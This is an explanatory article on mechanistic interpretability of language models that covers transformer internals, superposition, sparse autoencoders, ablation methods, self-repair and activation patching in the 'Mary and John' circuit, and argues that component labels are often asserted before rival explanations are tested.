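# Locating model components and naming features in neural networks: methods, evidence and the risk of premature labels

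## Locating a component and naming a feature are different claims

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of machine learning that studies the computations inside neural networks and how they produce a network's behaviour. Most of the networks it studies today are language models. Engineers design the procedure that trains such a model, but they do not write the rules it ends up following. As a result, people can see what a model does but know far less about how it does it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this an interpretability gap in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Researchers try to close the gap with experiments in which they record activity at particular points in the network, change it, and watch the output.

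Researchers make two kinds of claim in this work. A localisation claim is that a certain component makes a causal difference to a certain behaviour. A component is any part of the network that one can intervene on, and its activation is the number or vector it produces on a given input. The other kind of claim is a label, which is a short name, such as "deception" or "Golden Gate Bridge", for a component or for a direction in the space of its activations. Good evidence for a localisation claim can still be insufficient to determine the right label.

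### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token that might come next. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a tiny model by present standards, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". They traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads. A simple way to solve the task is to choose the name that does not belong to the giver.

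At each token's position the network keeps a running vector, the residual stream. In GPT-2 small it is 768 numbers long, according to Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VASAE*. It begins as the token's embedding, a learned vector for that token and its position, and each of the 12 layers adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as simply the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. At the end of the network, then,

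$$h_{\text{final}} = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{12}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{12} a_{\ell,j} + m_\ell\Big)$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding, $a_{\ell,j}$ is the output of attention head $j$ in layer $\ell$, and $m_\ell$ is the output of that layer's MLP block.

Attention heads move information between positions. A head assigns weights to the current and earlier positions, takes information from the heavily weighted ones, and adds it to the stream at its own position. Elhage and colleagues show that where a head attends is separable from what it copies. In the running example, the last position holds the word "to", and its stream contains no information about "Mary" until a head copies some there. Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) blocks work on one position at a time. The block multiplies the vector by a matrix, typically producing four times as many numbers as the stream has, passes each number through a nonlinear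 function, and maps the result back. The intermediate numbers are the neurons.

After the last layer the model compares $h_{\text{final}}$ with one output vector $w$ for each of its 50,257 tokens. The resulting scores are the logits, which a further step turns into probabilities. The logit difference is the score of the right answer minus the score of a chosen wrong one:

$$\text{LD} = \text{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \text{logit}(\text{John}) = (w_{\text{Mary}} - w_{\text{John}})\cdot h_{\text{final}}$$

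Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 over 100,000 sentences of this type, and the right name outscored the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time. Since the ratio of the two probabilities is $e^{\text{LD}}$, a difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The mean probability of the right name was only 49 per cent because many other words can follow "gave a drink to", whereas the logit difference compares only the two names.

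The final vector is a sum, so the logit difference can be split into one term for the embedding, 144 for the heads and 12 for the MLP blocks, if we ignore constant biases and a rescaling step called layer normalisation. Each term measures only a direct contribution. A head can also affect the logit difference by changing the output of later heads, and its own term does not include that effect.

### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

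Some neurons respond to more than one thing, and researchers call them polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are not rare. A 2020 study by Geva and colleagues, cited in the essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, found an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron in another small model.

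The leading explanation is superposition. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that a network represents, and researchers often take it to be a direction in activation space. In superposition a network stores more features than it has dimensions, by giving them directions that are almost, but not quite, at right angles. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced the effect on purpose. They trained small networks to squeeze a list of feature values $x$ into fewer numbers and then recover it:

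$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. When every feature was always active, the networks with 20 features and 5 dimensions kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, the networks stored more than five.

Two features in one dimension are enough to show why rarity matters. Suppose they point in opposite directions, so that $h = x_1 - x_2$, and the network recovers them as $\text{ReLU}(h)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-h)$. If $x_1 = 0.8$ and $x_2 = 0$, recovery is perfect. If $x_1 = 0.8$ and $x_2 = 0.5$, then $h = 0.3$ and the network recovers 0.3 and 0 instead of 0.8 and 0.5. This interference arises only when both features are active. If each is independently active on one input in a hundred, both are active on only one in ten thousand, so the extra feature adds little error on average. But neurons become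 harder to interpret, because a single neuron now takes part in many features.

It is less settled how far superposition explains the mixed neurons of real language models. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports strong superposition in such models, but Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis, partly because polysemantic neurons can arise without it. Bricken and colleagues give an example of a model with one on-off neuron and four equally common kinds of input, A to D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires for A alone, the model predicts the right token with certainty on A and splits its probability equally among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, for a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The second loss is lower,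 so training produces the mixed neuron.

A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to undo superposition. It is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied to Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, the reconstruction of an activation $x$ is

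$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i, \qquad f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + c_i)$$

Here $d_i$ is a dictionary direction and $f_i(x)$ is the strength with which the $i$-th unit, or latent, is active. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert\Big]$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes latent activity so that few latents are active on any one input, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the factor $\lVert d_i\rVert$, the autoencoder could reduce the penalty without changing its output by shrinking $f_i$ and lengthening $d_i$. Some newer variants drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ most active latents.

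Bricken and colleagues concentrated on a dictionary of 4,096 latents for a layer of 512 neurons. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. The latents don't capture the remaining variance, so labelling them leaves it unlabelled.

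The loss has no term for what a latent means or for how the model later uses the activation. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, add that several different dictionaries can reach a similar loss on the same data. A latent is therefore a candidate for a feature. Papers usually call latents "features" from the outset, which slightly overstates the evidence.

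### Four claims about one attention head

Claims about a component come in at least four strengths:

1. Correlation: its activation varies with X.
2. Effect: changing its activation changes the behaviour.
3. Operation: it carries out operation Y.
4. Representation: it represents concept Z.

Suppose a model completes the running example correctly and has an attention head, H, in a late layer. A researcher collects a few hundred sentences of the same type and trains a simple classifier that predicts the right name from H's activation 95 per cent of the time. This establishes a correlation, but H may have no influence on the model's answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a parallel from human vision. Researchers can decode the category of a seen object from activity across much of the visual system, yet only some of that activity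 predicts how people categorise the object.

The researcher replaces H's activation with its average over sentences about other people, and the logit difference falls from 3.5 to 2.0. This supports the localisation claim that H has an effect, at least on these sentences and under this replacement, but it doesn't show what H does. H might copy "Mary" to the last position, or it might lower the score of "John", which has already appeared twice. It might also copy no name and instead supply a signal that some later head needs to find "Mary". Any of these would explain the fall. The size of the fall doesn't help distinguish between them, because it includes the reaction of everything downstream. Hu and colleagues recall that a zebra finch's song breaks down at once when experimenters suddenly silence one brain region, whereas a bird with permanent damage to that region recovers.

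Finer measurements can distinguish these accounts. If H pushes "John" down, removing it should raise John's logit and leave Mary's unchanged. If H only signals a later head, cutting its direct route to the output should change nothing. Suppose instead that removing H lowers Mary's logit, that the drop occurs through the direct route, and that H copies "Anna" or "Tom" just as well when those names replace Mary. These results would rule out the first two accounts, but not the claim that H copies a name to the output.

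The tests so far don't show that H represents the recipient of the drink, because in every sentence the recipient has also been the only name to occur once. A head that singles out unrepeated names, and carries no information about who receives what, would have passed every test. The two explanations can be separated with the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary thanked John, and John gave a drink to". Mary is still the recipient, but neither name occurs only once. If H stops copying "Mary" here, the label "recipient" was wrong, but it remains true that H copied a name in all the earlier sentences.

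Researchers do not agree on what "represents" means. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, compare its senses across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science. In the loosest sense, a state represents whatever it carries information about, so the 95 per cent classifier would be enough to show that H represents the recipient. A more demanding sense also requires the information to be relevant to the system's goals or in a format that other parts could use. The most demanding requires that the system actually use it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) requires information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation, which means that H could carry the wrong recipient and cause the model to make the corresponding error. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects that last requirement, arguing that it adds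 nothing to the explanation of behaviour. Two researchers who both write that H represents the recipient can therefore be making claims of quite different strength.

Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them, using a ladder that runs from association through intervention to counterfactual claims. They put "encodes", "represents" and "performs" on the top rung. Between 47 and 54 per cent of the claims used wording stronger than the method supports, depending on how one treats conventional phrases. Most of these were one rung too high, typically because a paper described the result of an intervention as a mechanism. Language models annotated the claims and agreed only moderately with one another. The study measures how a reader could interpret the wording, and Joshi and colleagues expressly do not conclude that the underlying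 findings are unreliable.

### Premature labels

A label is premature if somebody asserts it before testing the rival explanations that predict the same observations, even if the label turns out to be true. Calling H a "recipient head" would have been premature until the researcher tried a sentence with no unrepeated name.

Testing can later justify a premature name. Wang and colleagues noticed that three late heads with a large effect on the logit difference attended mostly to the right name. They guessed that these heads copy whatever they attend to, and called them "Name Mover Heads". They then tested whether the heads perform the copying that the label describes, using names in general. When they simulated one of these heads attending fully to a name, that name was among the five top-scoring tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

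Names matter because readers draw conclusions from them. Templeton and colleagues give each latent in their dictionaries a serial number, which implies nothing about its meaning, but labelling latent 34M/31164353 "Golden Gate Bridge" makes a claim about what it represents. A label like "deception" matters more, because a reader may well infer that the latent is active when the model deceives, inactive when it is honest, and a good place to intervene to make the model honest. None of this follows from the latent being active on passages about deception, since a model also needs to process such passages to summarise a spy novel. Templeton and colleagues themselves warn that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things.

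Even a modest label can mislead. Zhang and colleagues train sparse autoencoders and name each latent after the nearest token embedding. They treat the name as a geometric identifier and report a score for how close the match is. Every latent has a nearest token, even if its direction lies far from all of them, so a reader who sees the name without the score cannot tell a close match from a poor one. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) found numerous latents whose automated labels, which a language model writes from the text that activates them, did not match what the latents did. Selective reporting makes the problem worse. The same paper criticizes published accounts for tending to show the most interpretable latents without making clear what proportion are less interpretable.

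## Removing components: ablation experiments

In an ablation experiment, researchers replace one component's activation with an uninformative value, run the rest of the network as usual, and measure how much the behaviour changes. For example, they might replace an attention head's activation with its average and measure how much the logit difference falls. Ablation is the most direct test of a localisation claim, but the result depends on the replacement value and on how later layers react, as well as on the component itself.

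Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, write the effect of removing component $A$ as

$$\Delta(A) = \mathcal{P}(M_{\setminus A}) - \mathcal{P}(M)$$

where $M$ is the full model, $M_{\setminus A}$ is the model without $A$, and $\mathcal{P}$ is the average loss on some task, so that a larger $\Delta$ means more damage. They compute the loss against the full model's own predictions, because the aim is to explain the model whether or not its answers are right. Other papers report the fall in accuracy or in the logit difference instead.

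### Four replacement values

Four ways of filling the gap are common, and each rests on an assumption.

- Zero ablation sets the activation to 0. It assumes that zero is what the component outputs when it has nothing to contribute.
- Mean ablation uses the component's average over many inputs. It assumes that the average is neutral and that later layers can cope with it, even if the component never outputs that value.
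- Resample ablation uses the component's activation on another input, drawn at random. The value is realistic, but it carries information about the wrong input, so researchers average over many draws.
- Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson propose, uses the constant $a^*$ that gives the lowest loss on the task. It assumes that any damage a better constant would have avoided is not due to losing the component.

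Li and Janson distinguish two ways that replacing a component's output can harm a model's performance, only the first of which measures what the component contributes. The replacement deletes the information about the input that the component would have passed to later layers. It can also insert misleading information, which they call spoofing, so that the model processes the input as if it were a different one or enters an internal state that never arose in training.

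The result of an ablation can depend on what replaces the component's activation. For example, a component might output 6 on half of the inputs and 4 on the other half, which is a constant 5 plus a signal of +1 or −1. A later unit switches on whenever its input is at least 4, so it is on for every input. Zeroing the component switches the unit off for every input, which is the largest possible effect. Replacing the activation with the mean, 5, or with a 4 or a 6 from another input changes nothing. Zeroing removes the constant offset along with the signal, and the loss of the offset accounts for the whole effect. The unit therefore depends on the component but doesn't use it to tell the two kinds of input apart.

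Now change the later unit so that it outputs the amount by which its input exceeds 4. That amount is 2 or 0, so this time the signal does matter. With squared error as the loss, the four methods give different answers:

| Replacement | Component's value | Later unit's output | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | always 0 | 2 |
| Mean | 5 | always 1 | 1 |
| Resample | 6 or 4 at random | 2 or 0, right half the time | 2 |
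| Optimal | 5 | always 1 | 1 |

All four ablations delete the same information. Zeroing does extra harm because the later unit responds to every input as if the signal were −1, and resampling does extra harm because half of the draws carry the opposite signal. The mean is the best constant here, but that isn't guaranteed. If the threshold were 5 instead of 4, the mean would give an error of 0.5, while a replacement value of 5.5 would give 0.25.

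Optimal ablation has the smallest possible effect of any replacement that doesn't depend on the input. This includes random replacements, because the effect of a random replacement is an average of the effects of constants, and an average cannot be lower than its smallest member. There is no formula for the optimal constant $a^*$, so researchers search for it. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from the mean and takes up to 1,000 steps of gradient descent, stopping early if the loss on held-out examples no longer improves.

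The choice of replacement makes a large difference. Li and Janson removed each attention head and MLP block of GPT-2 small in turn on the "Mary and John" sentences. For the median component, the effect under optimal ablation was 11.1 per cent of that under zero ablation, 17.7 per cent of that under resampling and 33.0 per cent of that under mean ablation. Most of the effect measured by the older methods was damage that a better constant would have avoided. The ranking of components also changed. As a reference, Li and Janson ranked components using replacements from the same sentence with different names. The rank correlation with this reference was 0.907 for optimal ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

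Optimal ablation can instead understate a component's importance. Because the constant is fitted to the task, it can supply whatever is common to all the task's inputs, such as the fact that the next word is a name. Ablating a component that provided only that fact would show no effect. Whether this counts as an error depends on the question, because a constant offset is part of what a component does even if it carries no information about the particular input.

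### Redundancy

Choosing a different replacement value doesn't help when two components do the same work. Suppose the behaviour equals the larger of two contributions, $y = \max(a, b)$, with $a = b = 3$. Removing either one leaves $y = 3, but removing both leaves 0. Removing components one at a time would therefore suggest that neither matters, although the behaviour depends entirely on the pair. If $b$ were 2, removing $a$ would lower $y$ by only 1, a third of what $a$ contributes.

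Removing groups of components reveals this kind of redundancy, but the number of possible groups grows quickly. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small already form 10,296 pairs, so it helps to know in advance which components might stand in for each other. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) examines induction heads, which help a model continue a sequence that it has seen earlier in the text. In GPT-2-large, removing the five strongest induction heads reduced the model's gain from repetition by only 3.6 per cent, whereas removing a community of 184 heads, a quarter of the model's total, eliminated it. Removing matched random groups reduced the gain by 20 to 24 per cent, so the number of heads removed explains part of the effect.

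### Self-repair

In the example with the maximum, the second component outputs the same value whether or not the first is present. In real networks, later components often change their output when an earlier one is removed, which researchers call self-repair. When Wang and colleagues removed the Name Mover Heads from GPT-2 small, other heads took over part of the copying. They named these Backup Name Mover Heads.

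McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about Honus Wagner's sport. For each layer, they compared its direct contribution to the logit of the model's top token with the fall in that logit under resample ablation. The fall should be at least as large as the direct contribution, since removing a layer can also disrupt later ones, but for most prompts and layers it was smaller. After they removed an attention layer, a later attention layer contributed more, and late MLP blocks, which normally lower the top token's logit, lowered it less. At middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70 per cent of the reduction in the logit. The model compensated in this way even though it was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network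 during training and that Wang and colleagues had suspected of teaching models to keep backups.

A toy model from the same paper shows how little we can learn from a null result. Let the output be $y = x + f$, where $x$ is the component under study and normally equals the input $u$. In the first version, a later component always cancels $x$, so $f = -x$. In the second, $f$ is 0 while $x$ is intact and becomes $u$ when $x$ is missing. Removing $x$ leaves $y$ unchanged in both versions, even though $x$ never influenced the output in the first and supplied all of it in the second. We can distinguish the versions by running the model intact, since $y$ is then 0 in the first and $u$ in the second.

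Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single heads on ordinary text rather than whole layers on factual prompts. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct contribution to it. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has compensated for the other 0.3. Across several model families, self-repair was partial and very noisy. For the same head, it varied from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's contribution.

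Part of this repair involves no component taking over anything. Before a model computes its logits, layer normalisation divides the final vector by a number $S$ proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the new divisor $S'$ is smaller and everything that remains counts for more. For an ablation with no other downstream effects, Rushing and Nanda derive

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

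where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct contribution. Take a logit of 15, a head that contributes 0.5, and a vector that shrinks by about 2 per cent, so that $S/S' = 1.02$. The logit changes by $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$. A tiny change in length has produced the whole apparent repair of 0.3. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30 per cent of a head's direct contribution on average, though they treat the figure as a rough indication. Zeroing tends to change the length most, which is one reason they advise against it. In one example, zeroing a head that supported the right token raised that token's logit.

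More recent work questions whether the remainder is repair either. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether factual statements were true, pairing each true statement with a false one. A component has one value on a statement and another on its partner. With $m$ for the midpoint of the two and $\Delta$ for the partner's value minus the statement's own, any replacement value $v$ amounts to a dose

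$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

of the component's signal. A dose of 1 leaves the signal intact, 0 removes it and −1 reverses it. For the component that outputs 6 or 4, mean ablation is a dose of 0 and resampling is a dose of 1 or −1. Zeroing is a dose of −5 on the inputs where the component outputs 6 and +5 where it outputs 4. So zeroing leaves the component with a hugely exaggerated signal, whose direction depends on the input.

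Ahmad and colleagues then varied the dose and measured how much each of 81 later neurons and other directions contributed to the verdict. Of these, 68 responded reliably, and lines fitted at three doses predicted the responses at doses in between fairly well ($R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model). If they were backups that switch on when the signal disappears, their contributions should have stayed flat and then bent. Of the 68, 52 moved against the signal. On this account, the opposition is already at work in the intact model, and an ablation only releases it. Normalisation explained at most 4.5 per cent of the response in the cases they checked. The evidence comes mainly from one task, read at one token, and from directions they chose because their weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so it does not establish the proposal that self-repair in general has this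 single explanation.

Whatever the mechanism, how much the rest of the network compensates for a lost component varies with model size. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) studied the "Mary and John" task in six Pythia models, which share their training data. They compared the models when the heads that copy the right name had lost 0.5 logits of their direct contribution to the logit difference. In the 410-million-parameter model, the rest of the network restored about 0.55, so the logit difference ended slightly above where it began. A researcher looking only at the output would have concluded that the copying heads do slight harm. In the 12-billion-parameter model, about 0.38 of the 0.5 was still missing at the output.

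Much of the difference comes from heads that push down whichever name the model is about to predict. They subtract about 1.1 logits in the intact small model and 0.2 in the large one, so the large model has less suppression to release. The large model still has working backups. In a second experiment, with a somewhat larger loss of direct contribution, Gupta and colleagues prevented selected backup heads from reacting, and the damage at 12 billion parameters grew by a further 0.30 logits. They relied mainly on zeroing in both experiments, but counted the effect of normalisation separately. The trend also appeared when they rounded the copying heads' weights to 4 bits instead of removing the heads. In the smallest model, 55 per cent of the lost contribution was missing at the output, compared with 91 per cent in the largest. All their prompts follow a few templates, and it's an open question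 whether other behaviours show the same trend.

*Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) reports that self-repair after layer removal also occurs outside language models, in models that make predictions from tables of data. However, one of these tabular models, TabPFN(2.5), typically did not recover when an early layer was removed.

Because of self-repair, a small ablation effect is only weak evidence that a component is unimportant. Self-repair interferes less with finding the most important components. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they stand out even after partial repair. Researchers are more likely to misjudge borderline components.

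### A transistor for one game

Even a large effect doesn't show what the component is for. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard methods of neuroscience to a classic computer chip. Engineers understand the chip completely, so the methods' conclusions could be compared with the truth. Jonas and Kording removed single transistors from a simulation of the chip and checked whether it could still run each of three video games, including Donkey Kong. Some removals stopped all three games, some stopped none, and some stopped only one.

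A transistor is a switch in some small circuit, for example one that adds two binary digits. If Donkey Kong happens to be the only one of the three games that depends on that switch, removing the transistor stops only Donkey Kong. By the usual logic of lesion studies, a researcher would then call it a Donkey Kong transistor. That name would be wrong, because the game's rules and pictures are in its program, not in the chip, which executes the program one simple instruction at a time. Removing the transistor would also stop a spreadsheet that used the same operation.

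Removing this transistor does stop this game and not the other two, so the localisation claim holds. The name also implies a purpose, but the only evidence for that is a test of three programs, and testing more might have revealed others that need the same transistor.

### Circuits for six tasks

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, made the corresponding comparison in language models. They tested five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, each with between 2 and 4 billion parameters, on six tasks: two-digit addition, evaluating logical expressions, the "Mary and John" sentences, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the easy and challenge sets of ARC, a benchmark of school science questions.

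For each of 1,000 examples per task, they ranked a model's components by estimated importance and kept the top 10 per cent. The task's circuit $S$ consists of the components that were kept on at least half of the examples. They built every circuit with two ranking methods, EAP-IG and RelP, which both estimate importance from gradients. They did this first with attention heads and MLP blocks as the components, then with individual MLP neurons, of which each model has more than 200,000.

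A circuit is consistent if different examples of a task use the same parts. With $C_i$ for the components that made the cut on example $i$, Li and Subramani measure this as

$$\text{reuse} = \text{average over } i \text{ of } \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

A circuit is specific if removing it harms its own task more than removing another task's circuit would. Let $\Delta_A^B$ be the accuracy that task $A$ loses when task $B$'s circuit is set to zero. The specificity gap for task $A$ is then

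$$\text{gap}(A) = \Delta_A^A - \tfrac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B$$

Removing a tenth of a network might hurt performance on any task, so they also removed random sets of components, matched to each circuit in size and in the mix of attention heads and MLP blocks. They define a circuit's necessity as the extra accuracy lost when it is removed instead of a matched random set, as a share of the model's normal accuracy.

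| | Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Mean necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Mean specificity gap (percentage points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks were consistent across examples but hardly specific to their tasks. Under EAP-IG, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by an average of only 0.7 points more than removing another task's circuit. Removing a task's neurons hurt that task far more than removing another task's neurons, but few of the neurons that mattered on one example mattered on most others. However, removing the neuron circuit for the "Mary and John" task left accuracy on that task unchanged, and the circuits for logical expressions were hardly necessary at either scale. In Gemma 2 2B,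 Li and Subramani also tested the latents of sparse autoencoders, which behaved much like neurons.

The results are not an artifact of zeroing. With mean ablation, the gaps were 1.6 and 6.9 points for heads and MLP blocks, and 36.1 and 30.7 points for neurons.

These results depend partly on the size of the parts. The EAP-IG circuit for addition contained 24 of the 26 MLP blocks in Gemma 2 2B, all 28 in Llama-3.2-3B and 35 of 36 in Qwen3-4B. A model that has lost nearly all its MLP blocks will probably fail at any task, so the gap is likely to be small. Too few MLP blocks remain outside the circuit to build a random control with the same mix of parts, so the necessity figure for addition partly reflects how much MLP blocks matter in general. When Li and Subramani kept only the top 1 per cent of components, the addition circuit was specific in most models. From 5 per cent upwards, most circuits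 harmed other tasks about as much as their own.

Components shared across tasks illustrate how a premature label could arise. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads belonged to all six EAP-IG circuits. One of these heads directed 34 per cent of its attention to the digits in addition problems, 47 per cent to the "true" and "false" values in logical expressions, and 47 per cent to the names in the "Mary and John" sentences. A researcher who had studied only addition might well have called it a digit head, or a name head if they had studied only the sentences.

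The phrase "the addition circuit" has a similar problem. It implies that there is only one such circuit, but EAP-IG and RelP identified different sets of components. Li and Subramani measure the overlap of two circuits as the number of components they share divided by the number that appear in either. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average, while the circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56, so changing the method changed the circuit more than changing the task did. If each circuit had 24 components, the two methods' circuits for the same task would share about 9, and EAP-IG's circuits for different tasks would share about 17.

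The phrase also suggests that the circuit's purpose is addition, which a gap near zero does not support. A more accurate description would be "the components that EAP-IG ranks in the top 10 per cent on at least half of our addition problems". It's clumsy, but it keeps the localisation claim without making a claim about purpose.

One result does suggest that some components are more specific to addition. Li and Subramani restricted each circuit to the components selected on every example, then removed only those that a second task's circuit did not share. For five of the tasks, this harmed other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more. For addition, it destroyed 95 per cent of the accuracy, compared with 25 per cent on the other tasks. But none of the other five tasks routinely requires the model to calculate with numbers, so the components might serve addition, arithmetic in general,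 or the handling of two-digit numbers. Testing subtraction problems would help to distinguish these possibilities.

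## Swapping activations between two runs: activation patching

Ablation deletes everything a component passes on about the input, so a large effect doesn't show which information mattered. Activation patching is more selective: researchers run a model on two inputs that differ in one respect, copy an activation from one run into the other, and measure how much the output changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Pairing this prompt with "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, so patching picks out the components that deal with the landmark, while pairing it with an Italian translation picks out those that track the language. A component that treats both prompts alike, for example by registering that a place name should follow, shows up in neither experiment.

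### Three runs and a recovery score

The basic procedure takes three runs.

1. In the clean run, the model processes an input that shows the behaviour, and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes a matched input that does not show it, and the researcher records the output.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted input again, but the researcher overwrites one component's activation with its value from the clean run. Everything downstream then recomputes.

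Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, express the result as the share of the lost logit difference that the patch brings back:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

In the clean input "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right answer is "Mary". Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" gives the corrupted input, whose right answer is "John". In every run, we compute the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John". If this difference is 3.5 in the clean run, −3.5 in the corrupted run and 0 in the patched run, the patch has restored 3.5 of the 7 points between the first two runs, a recovery of 0.5. A component that works against the right answer has a negative recovery. Each component needs its own patched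 run, so researchers often use gradient-based estimates in large models.

### Restoring a component and corrupting it

Researchers can also copy activations in the opposite direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, and measure how much the behaviour degrades. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising, and they call the procedure above denoising. Denoising tests whether a clean activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while noising tests whether that activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour.

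The two can give opposite results. Suppose components A and B are both on in the clean run and off in the corrupted run, and the output depends only on them.

| Output | Restore A in the corrupted run | Corrupt A in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| A AND B | stays off, because B is still off | switches off |
| A OR B | switches on | stays on, because B is still on |

A researcher who only restores single components would miss both inputs to an AND gate, and one who only corrupts them would miss both inputs to an OR gate. In transformers, a head that needs an earlier head's output behaves roughly like an input to an AND gate, and a head with a backup behaves roughly like an input to an OR gate.

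Denoising can also credit a late component with the work of earlier ones. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the score of "Prize" in response to the combination. With random words as the corrupted input, restoring the neuron alone brings "Prize" back, because the neuron's clean value already reflects the earlier computation. Restoring the head alone does nothing, since "Peace" is still missing. Noising shows that the circuit needs the head, the neuron and both words.

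### How Wang and colleagues traced the "Mary and John" circuit

The best-known result of patching is the circuit Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small for the "Mary and John" sentences, a task they call indirect object identification. They generated sentences from 15 templates and 100 first names, varying which name came first. To corrupt a sentence, they replaced its names with three unrelated ones, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". The corrupted sentence is still grammatical, but no name occurs twice and there is no single right answer.

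Patching a head in the ordinary way changes every later component that depends on it. Wang and colleagues wanted to know which components a head affects directly, so they devised path patching, which tests one route from a sending head to a receiver:

1. Run the model on the original and the corrupted sentence and save all activations.
2. Run the original again with the sender's output replaced by its corrupted value and every other head frozen at its original value. Only the MLP blocks and layer normalisation recompute, so the change cannot travel through another head.
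3. Save the input that the receiver would get in this run.
4. Run the original one last time, give the receiver the saved input, let everything after it recompute, and measure the logit difference.

The receiver can be the final residual stream, in which case patching measures the sender's direct effect on the logits. It can also be the query, key or value input of a later attention head. The query comes from the current position, and the keys come from the positions the head can attend to. Together they determine where the head attends, while the values determine what it copies.

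Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards. With the final stream as receiver, three heads most clearly supported the right name: 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where the first number is the layer and the second the head, both counted from 0. These three, called Name Mover Heads, gave the right name an average attention weight of 0.59. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, lowered the score of whatever name they attended to. Wang and colleagues called them Negative Name Mover Heads, but later experiments led researchers to revise that label.

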